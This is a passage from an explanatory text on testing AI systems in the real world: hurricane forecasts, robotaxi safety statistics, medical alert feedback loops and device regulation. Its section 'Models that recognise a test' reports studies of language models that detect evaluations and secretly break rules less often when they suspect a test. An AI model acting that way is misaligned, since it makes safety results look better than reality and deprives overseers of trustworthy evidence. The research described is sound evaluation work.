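In September 2026, Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* reported such a comparison. The article, by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, uses figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. They cover storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' positions better than any other publicly available model. Its average error was up to 30% smaller than the Center's official forecast error, and the gap was largest for forecasts five days ahead.

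DeepMind's model also ranked first for storm tracks in the 2025 Atlantic season, with the official forecast second (Local 10, *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game*, 2026). Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Leading for two seasons on storms that had not yet happened is strong evidence that the model is good, although successive forecasts for one storm are not independent.

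For wind strength, DeepMind's model only matched the official forecast, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than both. In 2025, a European AI model predicted tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but it predicted strength worse than a simple estimate from past climate. Its developers have since introduced a correction, which cut the strength error to a third of its original size when they applied it to the 2025 storms.

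Average error also leaves out how steady a track is from one forecast to the next, which matters to people planning an evacuation. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track had the smallest average error but jumped around. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right track sooner. The Center knowingly gives up a little accuracy for this steadiness, since officials can't keep ordering and cancelling evacuations.

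### Proving that a self-driving car rarely kills

Fatal crashes are so rare that even heavy use provides little evidence about them. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they caused fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

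If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, confirming it would take roughly 11 billion miles of driving, because the test would have to distinguish two similar rates. If the software had a major update during that time, the earlier miles might no longer count.

Companies therefore compare crashes that cause injuries, which are much more common. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Compared with what they would expect from human drivers in the same cities, they found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Few of the crashes were serious, so the first figure is less certain than it looks.

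The crash rate to expect from human drivers is open to dispute. Robotaxi companies have to report even minor crashes, while people often don't call the police. The US road safety agency has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Correcting for this is reasonable, but the correction depends on that estimate. It raises the human rate by 47%, so a robotaxi that is 80% safer than the corrected rate is only 71% safer than the uncorrected one.

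Critics also ask which drivers belong in the comparison. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment, and a city could save lives by tackling those directly. The mix of roads matters too, since motorways and city streets have different kinds of crash. Counting deaths also requires a rule about which crashes to include. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Whether that death is counted depends on whether the rule covers every crash involving a robotaxi or only those that robotaxis caused.

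I would still put more weight on tens of millions of miles than on any simulated test.

### When a model changes its own data

A held-out test assumes that the model has no influence on the examples. Once the model is in use, people act on its output, and their actions become part of the next set of data.

Wong and colleagues face this problem in their study of Epic's second model. They count a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient may then count as a case partly because of the alert. This would make the model look more accurate than it is. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably when the new model arrived, which suggests that the effect was small. Running both versions without showing doctors the alerts would have been a cleaner test, but the hospitals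 depended on the alerts for patient care.

A successful warning can also look like a mistake. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help. Nurses respond and keep 30 of those 40 from deteriorating. In the records, only 10 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorated, so the model's warnings appear to be right 10% of the time instead of 40%. If the developer retrains the model on those records, the new version may learn that such patients are safe and stop flagging them.

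People also learn from a model. At Penda, the share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the first study, apparently because clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered the warnings. Someone who monitored only the number of warnings might have concluded that the model was becoming less sensitive.

A comparison group helps to separate these explanations. Penda ran the assistant silently for the clinicians who didn't have it, so researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. Keeping such a group permanently would make monitoring far more informative, but once the evidence shows that a model helps, it is hard to justify withholding it from some patients just to get better data.

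### Models that recognise a test

A capable language model can also complicate testing by detecting that it is being tested and behaving differently. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of real tasks but in only 0.2% of the tasks it detects as tests. If it detects 80% of the test tasks, the measured rate will be 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.56%, less than a third of the real rate.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use by asking the models to classify 1,000 transcripts, some from each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, and the human comparison group reached 0.92. The models were better at spotting tests that involved tasks with software tools than tests that were chats.

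A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's testing, reports that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated safety test, the model wrote unprompted that it might be in a test. It may have recognised the test more often than that, since a model can respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

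Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to stop secretly breaking rules. In their 2025 tests, the rate of secret rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned the possibility of a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made secret rule-breaking less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

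Test scenarios often contain clues that the model is being tested, such as suspiciously tidy files, invented company names or an obvious temptation to misbehave. Developers try to remove these clues by making the scenarios more realistic. OpenAI has also taken real conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. These tests resemble real use because most of each conversation is real, but the method works less well for tasks in which the model has to act on outside systems.

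Anthropic tried a more direct method with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with the model recognising a test, and suppressed them. Bad behaviour then increased in some tests, which suggests that the ordinary results had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. The method depends on finding the right patterns, and suppressing them may change the model's behaviour in other ways. Monitoring a model in real use avoids having to imitate that use in a test, but any harm it detects has already happened.

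### Consent and regulation

Some tests on the public involve people who are not asked to take part, such as pedestrians who cross the road in front of a robotaxi. In the first Penda study, patients had signed the clinics' general consent form, and an ethics committee decided that they did not need to sign another. They could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study. In the later trial, researchers asked patients to consent to the trial itself, and 322 declined.

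Medical researchers generally consider it fair to randomise patients when experts don't know which treatment is better. At Penda, they didn't know whether the assistant would help clinicians or distract them. There would be no such uncertainty about a model that had already done badly in silent running, which is an ethical reason for following the steps in order.

Deploying a model without a trial is also an experiment on the public. When hundreds of hospitals switched on Epic's first sepsis model, their patients were subject to an untested intervention, with no comparison group to show whether it helped. A small randomised trial would have put fewer people at risk and produced better evidence.

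Before a medical device is released, regulators have mostly asked for evidence that it is accurate and safe. In 2020, according to MIT Technology Review's article on the Thai clinics, neither US clearance nor the European CE mark explicitly required an AI tool to improve patients' outcomes. Google's eye model already had a CE mark, which covered Thailand, when Beede and colleagues found the problems with lighting and internet connections.

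In the United States, a manufacturer can usually get a device cleared by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. A new kind of device may need more evidence. For IDx-DR, an eye-screening system that the FDA authorised in 2018, the manufacturer ran a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The system had to exceed accuracy targets set in advance, and it detected 87% of the patients with more than mild disease. Testing at ordinary clinics answers some of the questions that testing on stored photographs does not, but this trial did not measure whether screening saved anyone's sight.

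Some software never reaches this stage because US law does not treat certain programs that advise clinicians as medical devices. To qualify, a program must, among other conditions, let the clinician independently review the reasons for its advice. This requirement makes sense for a reminder about a guideline, but it is harder to apply to a large neural network because a busy clinician may not be able to check the reasons for its advice.

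In the United States, manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries that their medical devices may have caused. They also need permission for significant changes to a released device, but the FDA can approve a plan for future updates in advance, including how the company will test each one. The European Union requires manufacturers to collect evidence about safety and performance for as long as a device is in use, and its AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk systems.

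Incident reports are a poor way to detect a gradual loss of accuracy, because a patient whose eye disease is missed may not find out for years and may never connect it with a particular photograph. Random samples with fresh expert labels, like those from India, can reveal the loss sooner. Brant and colleagues believed theirs was the first large published analysis of this kind for an approved AI device in eye care, seven years after the FDA authorised the first such device. They acknowledged that such monitoring is costly, but recommended that every company do it and publish the results.
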